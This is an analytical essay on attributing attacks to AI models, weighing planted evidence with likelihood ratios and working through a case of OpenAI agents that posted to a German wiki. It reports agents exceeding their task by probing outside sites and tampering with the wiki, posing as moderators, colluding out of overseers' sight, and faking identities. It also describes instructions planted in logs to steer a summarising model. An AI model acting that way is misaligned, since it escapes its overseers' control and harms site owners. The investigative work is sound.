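Now suppose the investigators find three such markers: the tag, a username and a line in a configuration file. Suppose also that anyone who planted one would have planted all three. If the attacker used Heron, the chance of finding all of them is *a*³, or 0.512. If the attacker used something else, it is *d* + (1 − *d*) × *f*³, which is almost exactly *d*. With *d* at 0.1, the ratio is about 5.1. An analyst who treated the markers as independent would cube the unrounded ratio for one marker (about 7.9) and get about 498.

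| Chance of planting if the attacker didn't use Heron | Ratio for one marker | Correct ratio for three markers | Ratio if the analyst wrongly multiplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 800 | 512 million | 512 million |
| 0.1% | 400 | 512 | 64 million |
| 1% | 73 | 51 | 386,000 |
| 10% | 7.9 | 5.1 | 498 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.0 | 4.1 |

Three markers are weaker evidence than one in the last two rows, and even at 1 per cent. A real Heron attack leaves all three only about half the time, whereas the planter in this example always does. Once planting is the main alternative explanation, a complete set looks slightly more like the planter's work.

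#### What the calculation assumes

The formula treats the markers as independent when nobody plants them, whether they come from a real Heron attack or appear by accident. If a single setting in the agent software produces all three, they will appear or be absent together, so they count as one marker, with a ratio of 7.9.

The formula also assumes that a planter always plants the whole set, which can give absurd results. Suppose the tag and the username are present but the configuration line is missing. Because the formula assumes a planter would have added the line, it rules out planting, and the ratio rises to more than 140,000. But a planter might be lazy, or might leave an item out to make the evidence look natural. Investigators with an incomplete set should therefore give some probability to a planter who adds only part of it.

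The formula leaves out planting by an attacker who used Heron. This rarely matters, because few people would frame the model they are using. The probabilities also have to refer to the same marker, so *d* is the chance of a planted marker naming Heron, which is lower than the chance of any deception. If attackers plant a model's name 10 per cent of the time and choose equally among five models, *d* for Heron is 2 per cent and the ratio rises to 38. But they probably don't choose equally, and a famous model will have a higher *d* than an obscure one.

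Nobody knows the true value of *d*, so it may be easier to ask how low it would have to be for the tag to raise the probability of Heron to 95 per cent. If the odds start even, *d* must be below about 4 per cent. If Heron starts at 20 per cent, *d* must be below about 1 per cent. The investigators can then discuss whether they believe planting is that unlikely, which is easier than deciding whether it is 3 or 6 per cent likely.

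### Four checklists for estimating the risk

Intelligence analysts use four checklists to look for deception. *Notes on Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis* (2021) reproduces them from a textbook by Heuer and Randolph Pherson, and The Mind Collection's *Deception Detection* credits them to Pherson. The textbook advises analysts to worry about deception if any of the following is true:

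- The possible deceiver has done it before.
- The information arrives at a critical moment.
- It comes from a source whose honesty is in doubt.
- The conclusion depends on a single item.
- Accepting the item would mean changing an important assumption.
- Accepting it would mean spending a lot of money or effort.
- The possible deceiver can see how the target is reacting.

The hospital case qualifies because the case against Northlake depends on one session log from the attacker's server.

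#### Motive, opportunity and means (MOM)

MOM contains five questions, about the possible deceiver's motives, channels, risks, costs and feedback.

*Motive.* The investigators should ask who would gain if they blamed Northlake. A rival company might, or a government that wanted to embarrass the country where Northlake is based. Reuters' *Olympics hack highlights emerging 'false flags' threat* (2018) mentions reducing trust in security researchers as another possible aim. An ordinary criminal could plant a false lead to delay the investigators until the best evidence is gone. If the real provider deletes its prompts after 30 days, a month's delay may be enough.

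One test is whether a planter could count on investigators finding the marker. A comment in malware is a reliable channel, because analysts will certainly read it. A file on a server works only if police seize the server or the attacker leaves it exposed.

A state that planted evidence to frame a foreign company might face diplomatic trouble if someone found out, while a criminal who has already stolen a patient database risks little more by doing the same.

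One test in the textbook is whether the deceiver would have to give up valuable information to make the story believable. An attacker gives up nothing by planting a username. Fabricating a thousand consistent session logs would take time, although the attacker could now have a model write them.

Someone who plants evidence can add more if they see that it isn't convincing investigators. Press coverage gives some feedback, and an attacker who still has access to the hospital's email may be able to read the investigators' messages. Investigators should discuss the marker outside that email system and be suspicious of new evidence that resolves a doubt they have just expressed.

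Motive is often the least informative of the five questions, because someone has a reason to embarrass almost any large company. The answers about channels and costs depend more on the particular marker.

#### Past opposition practices (POP)

Under POP, analysts check whether the adversary has a history of deception and whether the present case fits the same pattern. If it doesn't, they look for another precedent, and if there isn't one, they consider whether changed circumstances would explain a new kind of deception.

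These questions are easier to answer about a known adversary. *Toward Practical Cyber Counter Deception* (Porter, 2016) describes how the Russian group APT28 disrupted the French television station TV5Monde while posing as supporters of Islamic State. An investigator who suspected APT28 of a later attack would have good reason to doubt any convenient claim of responsibility. The hospital's investigators don't know who their attacker is, so they can only ask how often similar attackers plant evidence.

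Counting known cases is an unreliable way to estimate how often attackers plant evidence. The count misses false flags that worked, because everyone still blames the wrong party, so the true rate may be higher. But Heuer warns that people overestimate the rate because successful deceptions are easier to remember than the many occasions when nobody tried one. Investigators should count all the similar cases they examined, including those with no sign of deception.

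POP also applies to AI agents, since some have faked identities and falsified their own transcripts. If an agent might have written the marker, both its past behavior and its operator's are relevant.

#### Manipulability of sources (MOSES)

The MOSES questions are about the source of the information. Could the possible deceiver control or manipulate the source? Why do the analysts consider it reliable? Does it have direct access to what it reports? How accurate have its past reports been?

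The source of a request tag is the record that contains it, so the answer to the first question depends on who kept that record. Northlake has direct access to its own usage data, while a journalist who reports what Northlake's spokesperson told them has only indirect access.

A source's good record can be misleading. The hospital's logging system may have been accurate for years, but that gives investigators little reason to trust it now if an intruder gained control of it last Tuesday.

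The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) recommends judging the source and the information separately, because an excellent source can pass on poor information. It also advises analysts to consider deception while they make these judgements, rather than in a separate review. For the hospital, this means that when analysts add an item to the matrix, they also record who could have planted it.

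If investigators use a model to summarise logs, an attacker could manipulate the summary by writing instructions into the logs to ignore certain files or to name Heron. A person should therefore read the original log lines behind any item that affects the conclusion.

#### Evaluation of evidence (EVE)

The first questions in EVE are whether the reporting is accurate and whether analysts have checked the whole chain of evidence, including translations. In a computer investigation, the chain includes every program that copied, converted or sorted a log. A program that reads Shanghai time as London time can put two genuine records of the same event eight hours apart, or seven in summer.

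Analysts then verify the critical evidence. Kaspersky exposed the Olympic forgery this way, by comparing the header with the code it was supposed to describe. The hospital's investigators could look for similar contradictions in the marked files. If the tag names a version of Heron that Northlake released in May, but the file dates from March, somebody has altered the file.

The remaining questions are whether another type of source conflicts with this one, whether another source supports it, and whether any expected evidence is missing. For example, a tag that agent software adds automatically should be on every request. If it is on only three of 400, the investigators need to find out why.

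#### Using the answers

The textbook recommends listing deception as a hypothesis in the matrix and entering the answers as evidence. But many of the answers are about how likely planting was in the first place, and those belong in the estimate of *d*. For example, the attacker's ability to edit a file would be the same whether or not they edited it, so it can't show that they did. A contradiction between the header and the code should have its own row in the matrix, because it would be very unlikely in a genuine file. An analyst who uses the same answer in both the matrix and the estimate of *d* counts it twice.

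The checklists don't include scores, so careful investigators may estimate *d* differently. If three investigators put it at 2, 5 and 20 per cent, the tag's likelihood ratio is 38, 16 or 4 respectively. They should run the matrix with the lowest and highest values. If the leading hypothesis changes, the finding depends on their opinion about planting, and they should say so.

### Evidence that is expensive to fake

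Whaley believed every deception leaves at least two clues, one from what the deceiver is hiding and one from what they are showing in its place. Porter doubts that investigators can rely on this in computer cases. An army that wants the enemy to see extra aircraft has to build and move decoys, but an attacker can create a false digital trace with a few keystrokes and delete a real one just as easily.

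He suggests looking instead at the organisation an operation would need, including how many people would have to work on it and keep it secret, who paid for it, and whether the group that claims responsibility has any history. He applies this to APT29, a group he describes as backed by Russia. Its emails looked much like ordinary criminal spam, but a small gang couldn't easily have imitated how quickly it worked, how fast it recovered when defenders removed it, or how carefully it chose which technical staff to target.

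AI agents make Porter's test less reliable. One person with coding agents can now attack many companies, as in the OALABS case, so fast, sustained work no longer shows that many people were involved.

The same idea may be more useful for identifying a model when applied to its abilities. An attacker can type Heron's name but can't make a weaker model do what only Heron can do. If the attack required a technique that Heron regularly manages and the other candidates almost never do, that is better evidence than the tag. Poor work is weaker evidence against Heron, because an operator can limit a strong model or tell it to perform badly. Investigators also have to test the models with similar software and enough attempts, or they may mistake a bad set-up for a lack of ability.

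#### Making the planter work in two places

A second organisation's records are harder to fake, and we can use the formula to calculate how much they help. In the tag example, *a* is 0.8, *f* is 0.001 and *d* is 0.1. Suppose Northlake's usage data also contains a session that matches the attack. Assume that such a match would appear in 80 per cent of real Heron attacks and by accident one time in a thousand. Assume also that someone who planted the tag would have only a 2 per cent chance of creating a false match at Northlake.

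If the attacker used Heron through Northlake, the probability of seeing both is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. If they used something else, it is about 0.0021, nearly all of it from the possibility that a planter successfully forged both. The ratio of the two probabilities is about 305. Three markers on the attacker's own server gave a ratio of only 5.1, so the investigators would do better to spend a day getting a second organisation to check its records than searching the same server for a fourth marker.

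The 2 per cent estimate would be much too low if the attacker could open an account with Northlake and send it a copy of the attack's prompts. Investigators should therefore check that the session's outputs came before the commands that supposedly used them, and that the attack could not have continued without those outputs. They should make the same checks when the evidence is a watermark.

#### Setting a test the planter didn't expect

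Stech and Elsässer also discuss the British scientist R. V. Jones, who recommended experiments that force an adversary to reveal more. Before Midway, for example, Japan could have pretended to attack in the Coral Sea. If no US carriers had responded, the radio traffic would have looked suspicious.

Investigators can run a similar test if the attacker's agent is still active, by putting a new kind of file or login form in a decoy system and watching what the agent does with it. Someone who planted evidence may have prepared a false name but probably hasn't prepared a false way of handling every unfamiliar task. In the honeypot experiments, for example, agents that lied could still be identified by their writing style most of the time.

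### Missing logs

Deleting evidence is often easier than forging it. Heuer describes an experiment in which experts received a diagram of everything that could go wrong with a system, but some got a version with parts left out. Those experts largely overlooked the omissions, which should have been easy to spot, and their judgements suffered. Investigators can guard against this by listing the records they would expect under each hypothesis before they look at the records they have.

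Heuer's question about whether a missing record should have been visible can become a calculation. If the attacker used Northlake's service, its search comes back empty unless three things all happen: the system creates a record, the record survives and the search finds it. So:

chance of an empty search = 1 − (chance of creation × chance of survival × chance of finding it)

Suppose Northlake creates a record 99 per cent of the time and its search finds 90 per cent of the records that still exist. If the investigators ask after six weeks, when perhaps 30 per cent of the relevant records survive, the search has a 73 per cent chance of finding nothing even if the attacker used Northlake. It would always find nothing if the attacker had used another provider, so an empty search counts against Northlake's involvement by only about 1.4 to 1. If Northlake had preserved 98 per cent of the records,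 the 73 per cent chance would fall to 13 per cent, and an empty search would count against its involvement by about 8 to 1.

*Detecting Deception Within a Probabilistic Modelling Framework* (McNaught, 2011) likewise found that including negative evidence as well as positive observations improved performance. An analyst who records only what they found loses some of the most useful information about deception, such as the absence of carrier sightings before Midway.

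A gap in a log needs different treatment from a log that never existed. Suppose the hospital's log covers 30 days and has one two-hour gap, which includes the moment of the break-in. A gap caused by a random fault would include that moment about once in 360 times. A gap left by someone deleting their traces might include it 90 per cent of the time. The position of the gap therefore favours deletion over a random fault by about 324 to 1.

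The gap in the log is strong evidence that somebody deleted part of it, but it is almost no help in identifying which model they used. An attacker would want to hide the break-in whether they used Heron or something else, so the likelihood ratio between the models is close to 1. Investigators who already suspect Northlake could easily read the gap as a cover-up by Northlake, although the hospital kept the log and Northlake may have had no access to it.

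Who could have deleted a record matters for the same reason. If Northlake's records have a two-hour gap at the time of the attack that only its staff could have created, the company needs to explain the gap. But it could be hiding an embarrassing security failure that had nothing to do with Heron.

### Suspecting too much

Investigators who learn about false flags may start to suspect them too readily. Whaley found ten cases in which detailed military plans reached the enemy before an attack. The enemy believed all five sets of fake plans and rejected four of the five genuine sets as fakes. Ten cases are too few for a reliable rate, but they show that people can both trust planted evidence and dismiss genuine evidence. Heuer adds a case from November 1977, when President Sadat of Egypt announced that he would visit Jerusalem. The announcement was sincere, but Israeli military intelligence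 thought it was most likely a trick to hide preparations for war.

Heuer thinks deception appeals to analysts as an explanation because it makes confusing facts look like somebody's plan, when the real cause may be a mistake or coincidence. Detecting deception also makes the analyst look clever. Advising analysts to be more suspicious may not help, because people direct their suspicion at whatever contradicts their existing view.

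#### A hypothesis that fits everything

Heuer writes that once an analyst assumes deception, the idea becomes "almost immune to disconfirmation". He mentions that the CIA long struggled to decide whether Yuri Nosenko, an apparent Soviet defector, was genuine. The Soviets might have let Nosenko reveal accurate information to build trust or sent him to mislead with wrong information, so neither would have ruled out deception.

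A planting hypothesis must be specific enough to test. "Someone framed Northlake" fits almost any evidence, but "The attacker ran an open-weight model and added Heron's name to the scripts afterwards" has consequences that investigators can check. Copies of the scripts that the hospital's network captured during the attack shouldn't contain the name, and files on the server should show later editing times. If the captured copies do contain the name, that counts strongly against this version of the hypothesis.

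An analyst can always make the planting hypothesis fit conflicting evidence by adding that the attacker edited the scripts before sending them, or changed the clock. Each addition should lower the hypothesis's starting probability, because otherwise no test could count against it. If the original hypothesis had a 10 per cent chance of being true and the attacker would have changed the clock in one such case out of five, the version that includes the clock change starts at 2 per cent.

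#### The guilty party's excuse

The possibility that evidence was planted can also help the guilty. The FBI blamed North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, but many experts and some security companies doubted this conclusion, partly because someone could have planted the technical evidence to frame North Korea. Porter argues that, if the FBI was right, the attackers hardly needed to hide their traces, because the suggestion of forgery was enough to create doubt.

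If investigators found an AI model's name in an attack, the company that makes the model could suggest that someone had planted it. The company's denial would be weak evidence either way, because an innocent company would deny involvement, and so might one that had something to hide or hadn't searched properly. If 95 per cent of innocent companies and 80 per cent of involved ones would deny it, a denial favours innocence by only about 1.2 to 1. The investigators should ask the company who it thinks planted the name and how, so that they can check the answer.

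Proof of a forgery doesn't completely clear the model it points to, either. Stech and Elsässer describe a tactic called the double play, in which a deceiver presents the truth in a suspicious way so that the target rejects it. An attacker who used Heron could plant an obviously fake Heron marker for investigators to find. If this happens in 1 per cent of attacks that use Heron, and attackers plant fake Heron markers in 10 per cent of attacks that use other models, a proven forgery is 10 times as likely if the attacker used another model. That is good evidence against Heron's involvement, but genuine usage data from Northlake could still outweigh it.

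## A worked case: the agents on a German wiki in 2026

DseWiki is a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. It had received about 20 edits in ten years when AI agents started filling it with messages to one another in May 2026. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that they left roughly 17,000 posts there and about a thousand more on other public wikis.

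Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd found the posts in late August while searching the open web for stray agents. With two colleagues, they published their findings on collusion.wiki on 4 September in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. Their "best guess" was that the agents were working on a task inside OpenAI. The four could read the agents' posts on the wiki but had no access to OpenAI's records.

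OpenAI confirmed the next day that the agents were its own. An analyst on 4 September didn't know that, and had to work with evidence that was mostly public and in several places easy to fake.

### The evidence on 4 September

The posts showed agents answering sets of questions, usually five, about facts buried in public statistics. They had plenty of time for the first question and very little for the rest. In one set, they believed they had 15 minutes and 44 seconds for the first question, then a break of 43 and a half minutes, then windows as short as 65 seconds. They used the wiki to pass one another answers and links.

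The agents posted under more than 3,700 names. About half of these suggested a connection with OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher" and "OAIResearchMar26". About 98.5 per cent of the edits came from addresses belonging to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Seetharaman and Satter reported for Reuters that OpenAI sometimes uses Azure (*OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*).

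The agents first managed to post on DseWiki on 24 May. Their activity jumped on 16 June, and three days later one of them noticed that a moderator was deleting their pages in alphabetical order. On 21 June, the site received its first visits from addresses connected with OpenAI. The agents had edited the wiki on 26 of the previous 30 days, but they stopped on 22 June. On 26 June, the site received visits from 33 OpenAI-related addresses. The agents returned only on 1 and 2 July.

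### Four explanations

"OpenAI's agents did it" could mean that the agents ran on an OpenAI model or that OpenAI itself was running them. The researchers guessed the second, so the claim to test is that agents running inside OpenAI wrote most of the posts. The claim is about most posts, not all, because anyone can edit the wiki and a few posts by copycats shouldn't make it false.

- *Internal*: OpenAI was running the agents itself, for training or testing.
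- *Customer*: someone outside OpenAI was running agents on OpenAI's models.
- *Other developer*: the agents ran on another company's model.
- *Staged*: someone imitated OpenAI's agents so that investigators would blame the company.

The list leaves out people typing by hand, because the posts came too fast and answered one another too closely. TNW's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* (2026) argues that this coordination raises confidence more than the names or addresses do. It does raise confidence that the writers were AI agents, but it helps little in deciding whose agents they were, because any company's agents might coordinate if they could read one another's posts.

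### How easily someone could have faked each item

*Names.* Some of these agents posed as the wiki's moderators, so at least some of the names were false. The roughly 1,850 OpenAI-like names are also not 1,850 separate pieces of evidence, because the agents read one another's posts and could have copied the naming habit from a few early ones. Another company's model might also have named OpenAI by mistake, since Krishna and Jain found that models that misidentify themselves mostly name well-known companies.

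Someone planting evidence would not need to fake an Azure address, because they could rent a machine there. TNW also objects that Azure hosts a great deal besides OpenAI. Microsoft could have said who rented the machines, but as of 4 September it had not done so publicly.

To fake the timed tasks by hand, a person would have to invent thousands of dull posts about wages and school statistics, which would be tedious. A planter could instead have agents work on real questions, which would be convincing and take fairly little effort. The tasks are also less specific to OpenAI than they look, because any company building a search agent might train or test it this way, and so might a customer.

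According to SiliconANGLE, the visitors to the wiki came from OpenAI's San Francisco network and moved around the site like people, not programs. Forging such visits would have been hard because a planter would have needed access to that network. Prompting real visits would not have been hard, since a planter could have sent OpenAI's staff an anonymous email with a link. The visits could also have an innocent cause, as a moderator who had spent days deleting pages by "OpenAIResearcher" might well have written to OpenAI.

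*The stop.* Whoever controlled the agents could stop them at any time, so this is easy to fake.

#### Could a planter have timed the stop?

DseWiki publishes its visitors' IP addresses, and collusion.wiki warns readers about this before they follow a link there. Someone staging the agents' activity could therefore have watched the list, seen OpenAI's addresses appear on 21 June and stopped the agents the next day. An investigator would then conclude, as the researchers did, that OpenAI had probably discovered its agents and shut them down.

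Timing the stop would have taken almost no effort once the agents were running. But the planter would have had to recognise the addresses, react within about a day and expect an investigator to compare the two logs. They also would have staged the deception on a nearly abandoned website, where it went unreported for two months. Someone who wanted to embarrass OpenAI could have chosen a busier site or tipped off a journalist. A timed stop is therefore possible, but it requires a planter who was patient and yet surprisingly careless about whether anyone noticed the deception.

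A customer might have stopped for more ordinary reasons. OpenAI might have found the misuse, looked at the wiki and closed the account. The log would then show the same visits followed by the same end to activity. The brief return in July does little to separate the explanations, because it could mean an incomplete shutdown, a customer with a new account or a planter trying to make the evidence look more realistic.

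#### Could someone have back-dated the posts?

An ordinary editor can't choose the date of an edit, because the wiki's server adds it. Someone who ran the server or had broken into it could have changed the dates. The visitor list comes from the same server, so its match with the edit history is weaker evidence than a match between two organisations' records would be. Seetharaman and Satter report that the agents had also tried to tamper with the site, which is a good reason to ask the host whether its logs were intact.

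Wholesale back-dating still seems very unlikely. A forger would have needed matching histories on other sites where the agents had posted, including PublicTestWiki and Uncyclopedia, and a moderator willing to claim falsely to have deleted the pages in June. Web archive copies and OpenAI's record of its staff's browsing could have tested this further.

Missing posts are a more realistic problem. DseWiki keeps old edits only if they are longer than 64 characters, and a few deleted pages cannot be recovered. However, nothing suggests that the lost posts named a different company.

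### The full matrix

Each cell in the matrix has one of Heuer's marks and an estimate of how likely the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true. Each estimate takes the rows above it as given, so the last row is the chance of the stop once OpenAI had visited. The author chose the percentages for illustration and already knew the answer, so the result doesn't show whether the method would have worked at the time.

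| Evidence | How easy to fake | Internal | Customer | Other developer | Staged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About half the names suggest OpenAI | Very easy | + 50% | + 40% | − 10% | + 95% |
| Nearly all edits came from Azure | Easy | + 60% | + 30% | − 10% | + 50% |
| Agents worked on timed lookup tasks | Laborious by hand, easier with agents | + 50% | + 30% | + 30% | − 10% |
| OpenAI-related addresses visited from 21 June | Hard, but a planter could invite them | + 60% | + 30% | − 10% | − 20% |
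| Editing stopped on 22 June, with a brief return | Easy for whoever ran the agents | + 60% | + 40% | −− 5% | − 20% |

The stop has a probability of only 60 per cent under Internal because a company that notices odd behaviour doesn't always end it. According to OpenAI's account of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which collusion.wiki summarises, responders traced a 27 June alert to evaluations and decided the run could continue.

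If a double minus counts as two, Other developer has five minuses and Staged has three. Internal and Customer have none, so the standard method ends in a tie between the two most plausible explanations. Heuer would tell the analyst to merge them or look for evidence that distinguishes them. Merging them would leave the question unanswered, because OpenAI's responsibility for a test it ran itself differs from its responsibility for what a customer did.

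The percentages do separate them when combined with starting odds. Suppose that, before looking at the five items, the analyst gives Internal 20 per cent, Customer 40, Other developer 35 and Staged 5. Customer starts ahead because customers run far more agents than developers do in tests. Internal would start much lower if OpenAI's agents hadn't used an improvised message board before attacking Hugging Face in July.

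Multiplying down the first two columns gives:

Internal: 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.0108

Customer: 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.0017

Repeating the calculation for the other two hypotheses and dividing each result by the total gives Internal a probability of 86 per cent, Customer 14 per cent, Staged a little under 1 per cent and Other developer 0.04 per cent. The last figure implies far more confidence than a product of five guesses can justify. It means only that this explanation needs several unlikely things to have happened together.

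### Changing the assumptions

The next table removes items of evidence or changes the least certain figures.

| Change | Internal | Customer | Other developer | Staged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 14% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Ignore the names | 83% | 17% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Ignore the Azure addresses | 75% | 24% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Ignore the timed tasks | 76% | 20% | under 1% | 3% |
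| Ignore the visits and the stop | 63% | 30% | 2% | 5% |
| Ignore the addresses, visits and stop | 44% | 42% | 9% | 4% |
| A planter would have a 90% chance of attracting OpenAI's staff and a 90% chance of timing the stop | 75% | 12% | under 1% | 13% |
| Customers are as likely as OpenAI to use Azure and set such tasks | 65% | 35% | under 1% | under 1% |

The names hardly affect the result, though they attract the most attention. The server's logs matter much more. If an analyst distrusts the logs completely, the Internal and Customer hypotheses rank about equally.

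Raising the starting probability of staging from 5 to 50 per cent, while keeping the other hypotheses in proportion, brings its final probability to only 13 per cent. Assuming instead that the planter was very good at attracting OpenAI's staff and timing the stop also gives 13 per cent. Making both changes makes staging the most likely hypothesis, at 74 per cent. An analyst who believes this was a false flag therefore has to believe both that one was likely from the start and that the planter was unusually skilful.

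Customer is the more serious rival to Internal. Together they have at least 86 per cent in every row, so the evidence that the agents used OpenAI's models is stronger than the evidence that OpenAI was running them. On 4 September a careful analyst could have called the first claim almost certain and the second probable. The records that would distinguish Internal from Customer were all private: Microsoft's rental records, OpenAI's list of its own tests, and the agents' reasoning, which collusion.wiki says could have revealed much more about their motives.

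#### The unnamed insiders

Reuters also had testimony from two people familiar with the matter, who told Seetharaman and Satter that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet. If such testimony were ten times as likely under Internal as under any other hypothesis, it would raise the probability of Internal from 86 to 98 per cent.

That is a bigger change than any single technical item produces. Readers had to trust, with no way to check, that the two people had direct knowledge and weren't repeating what they had heard about the researchers' findings. An analyst should report the conclusion with and without their statements.

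OpenAI's response that day was less useful. A spokesperson said the company couldn't respond properly to a report it hadn't seen, but also that the activity had nothing to do with Hugging Face. The second remark sounds as if the company already knew about the agents, but the spokesperson could also have been responding to what the reporters had just described.

### OpenAI's confirmation

On Saturday 5 September, OpenAI acknowledged what it called the "wiki incident" in a post on X. The company described the agents' behaviour as misalignment, meaning an AI system fails to do what people intended. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI saw this as another example of behaviour it had already documented in its internal coding agents and in its safety notes for GPT-5.6.

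OpenAI's admission is believable mainly because it was embarrassing. If the agents had belonged to a customer or another developer, OpenAI would have had good reason to say so. The admission establishes that the agents were OpenAI's, and OpenAI's comparison of them with its internal agents makes the Customer hypothesis unlikely.

OpenAI's statement doesn't establish which model the wiki agents ran on. It mentioned GPT-5.6 when describing where OpenAI had seen similar behaviour, and didn't name the model on the wiki. An unreleased model was behind most of the Hugging Face attack, but that gives little reason to think the wiki agents ran on it too, because collusion.wiki considers them a separate group and OpenAI also said the two incidents were unrelated. METR could work out the mix of models in the Hugging Face case only because OpenAI gave it transcripts.

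An outsider might try a classifier on the 17,000 posts, which is far more text than most investigators get. But the posts contain a lot of copied text, nobody outside OpenAI has samples from its unreleased models for comparison, and more than one model could have been involved.

The purpose of the task is also unclear. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) described it as probably a test of hacking ability, but the posts are about looking up statistics. The researchers couldn't tell whether the task was part of training or testing.

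*OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the company's statement also didn't say when it found out, and CTech reported that OpenAI gave no further details at first. The visits on 21 June suggest that somebody at OpenAI knew by then, but whoever opened the page may not have told senior managers for weeks.

A dated record exists outside the company. The European Commission told reporters it had received OpenAI's incident report about the wiki, but wouldn't say when. That date would be the latest OpenAI could have decided the matter was serious enough to report.

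OpenAI has also not said that it stopped the agents on 22 June. That is still an inference from the dates, although a much stronger one now that the agents are known to be OpenAI's.

### From the wiki to other sites

Once the wiki posts were public, other people looked for the same agents elsewhere. On 9 September Satter and Seetharaman compared findings from six investigators or groups, each with more than ten new sites. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18, and Von Arx's group counted 23. Their methods included searching for text identical to that on DseWiki, matching usernames, and looking for the same obscure questions, such as ones about cancer rates in Iowa.

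Those clues vary widely in strength. A long, meaningless string that appears on two sites in the same week is hard to explain without a common source. But a username is easy to copy, and two companies' agents could easily receive the same question if both were using a public test.

Many of the finds were also tiny. Fortune (2026) describes nearly 30 edits on a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher built. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), volunteers hadn't traced most of the new sites to any company, and OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki.

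Investigators can't simply extend OpenAI's confirmation from one site to the next. Suppose an investigator is 80 per cent sure that the wiki agents also posted on a second site, and links a third site to the second with the same confidence. The chain connecting the third site to DseWiki then has a probability of only 64 per cent. Each new site needs its own link to the confirmed agents or, better, its own confirmation. The University of Toronto got something close to confirmation when OpenAI contacted it about possible activity on its link-shortening service.

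#### Data USA, Australia and New Mexico

Researchers at the AI research organisation Transluce and elsewhere found related activity in the records of urlquery, a service that opens web pages and checks them for threats. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes three sites that agents apparently tried to break into after failing to get data by ordinary means. The researchers found no sign that any attempt in these records succeeded.

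They connect two of the three to the confirmed wiki agents through shared targets, tactics and timing. One is Data USA, a statistics site that agents probed on 28 May, four days after their first post on DseWiki. Data USA also appears in the names of the agents' wiki pages, including one about cashiers and one about construction wages. The other is a data service of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, which agents probed on 20 and 21 June, just before the wiki went quiet.

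Shared targets are weaker evidence if investigators went looking for them, because a search for Data USA will find requests to Data USA whoever sent them. The timing is a better link. The main burst of similar traffic on urlquery, which had begun in mid-April, collapsed on the same day as the activity on the wiki. If the two were unrelated and the urlquery traffic was equally likely to end on any day in those ten weeks, the chance of a match would be about 1 in 70.

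The collapse also helps with the original case. DseWiki's moderator couldn't have caused it by deleting pages, and someone back-dating the wiki would have had to alter another organisation's records too. Someone planting the evidence would have had to run both operations and stop them together. The collapse doesn't help distinguish Internal from Customer, because closing a customer's account could have ended both operations just as quickly.

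The third site was the University of New Mexico's digital library, which agents targeted on 25 and 26 May. Cable and colleagues don't directly link this attempt to the confirmed agents, although it came only two days before the attempt on Data USA and went through the same service. That caution is sensible because agents unconnected to the wiki may have used the service too. Cable and colleagues found similar traffic on urlquery as early as 6 March and as late as 16 September, with weaker signs from November 2025.

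For Australia, better evidence came on the day the findings were published, when the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that OpenAI's agents had got into several government websites. OpenAI acknowledged its involvement, although whether the access was a hack is disputed. Cable and colleagues think the announcement probably covers the activity they found.

#### Ten thousand tags

A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) added records from Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive. On 17 June, agents had used the archive to send more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education site. More than 10,000 of these requests included a tag beginning with "oai", a common abbreviation for OpenAI.

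Of the tagged requests, 99.6 per cent used settings that match one question in DeepSearchQA, a public benchmark for search agents. The question asks which of four states had the most school counsellors per student who reported race-related harassment or bullying. Google wrote the benchmark, but anyone can download the questions, so the match is no reason to suspect Google.

The 99.6 per cent figure is good evidence that the tagged requests belonged to a single job. An analyst should therefore count the 10,000 tags as one marker, since one line of code could have added them all. Under the planting formula, if there is a 2 per cent chance that someone would plant such a tag, it can't favour OpenAI by more than 50 to 1, however many times it appears.

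The real chance of planting may be lower, because a planter would have had to hide the label at the end of web addresses in a Portuguese archive, where investigators might never have looked. The label could also be a coincidence, since libraries use "oai" in catalogue record identifiers under a standard called the Open Archives Initiative, but it is hard to see why those letters would appear in requests for school statistics.

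One of the tags also contains a clue about its date, a 17-digit number after "oai". Computers often store the time as time elapsed since the start of 1970, and read that way the number gives 08:03:28 UTC on 17 June 2026. Arquivo dated its copy of the page 17 seconds later, at 08:03:45. The program apparently put the current time into the tag as it sent the request, so a later forgery is unlikely, at least in this example. But any developer's program could add the time in this way.

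The benchmark match makes it more likely that somebody was training or testing an agent than that an ordinary user wanted the answer. It doesn't show that OpenAI was responsible, because universities and start-ups also run public benchmarks. To argue for an internal test, an analyst needs both the tag, which names the company, and the benchmark match, which identifies the task. The date also fits, since activity on the wiki had jumped the day before. Roughly 95 per cent of the requests had no tag, so attributing them to the same agents depends on their timing and the data requested.

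#### Library and Archives Canada

The weakest case in the second report has no such tag. Arquivo recorded 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June, apparently searching for divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Thirteen of the requests contained attempted attacks, which seem to have failed.

Cable and colleagues don't confidently attribute these to OpenAI. They found the same use of Arquivo, interest in obscure facts and kind of probing as in activity they had attributed to the company, all within the same few weeks. One of the two dates is the day of the Data USA attempt. But another developer's agents might search for old divorce records in much the same way, so the likelihood ratio may not be far above 1.

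The Canadian library's logs may not help much, because requests sent through an archive come from the archive's address. Arquivo would be the better place to ask, if it kept the addresses of the people or programs that used it.

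## Stating the finding and its confidence

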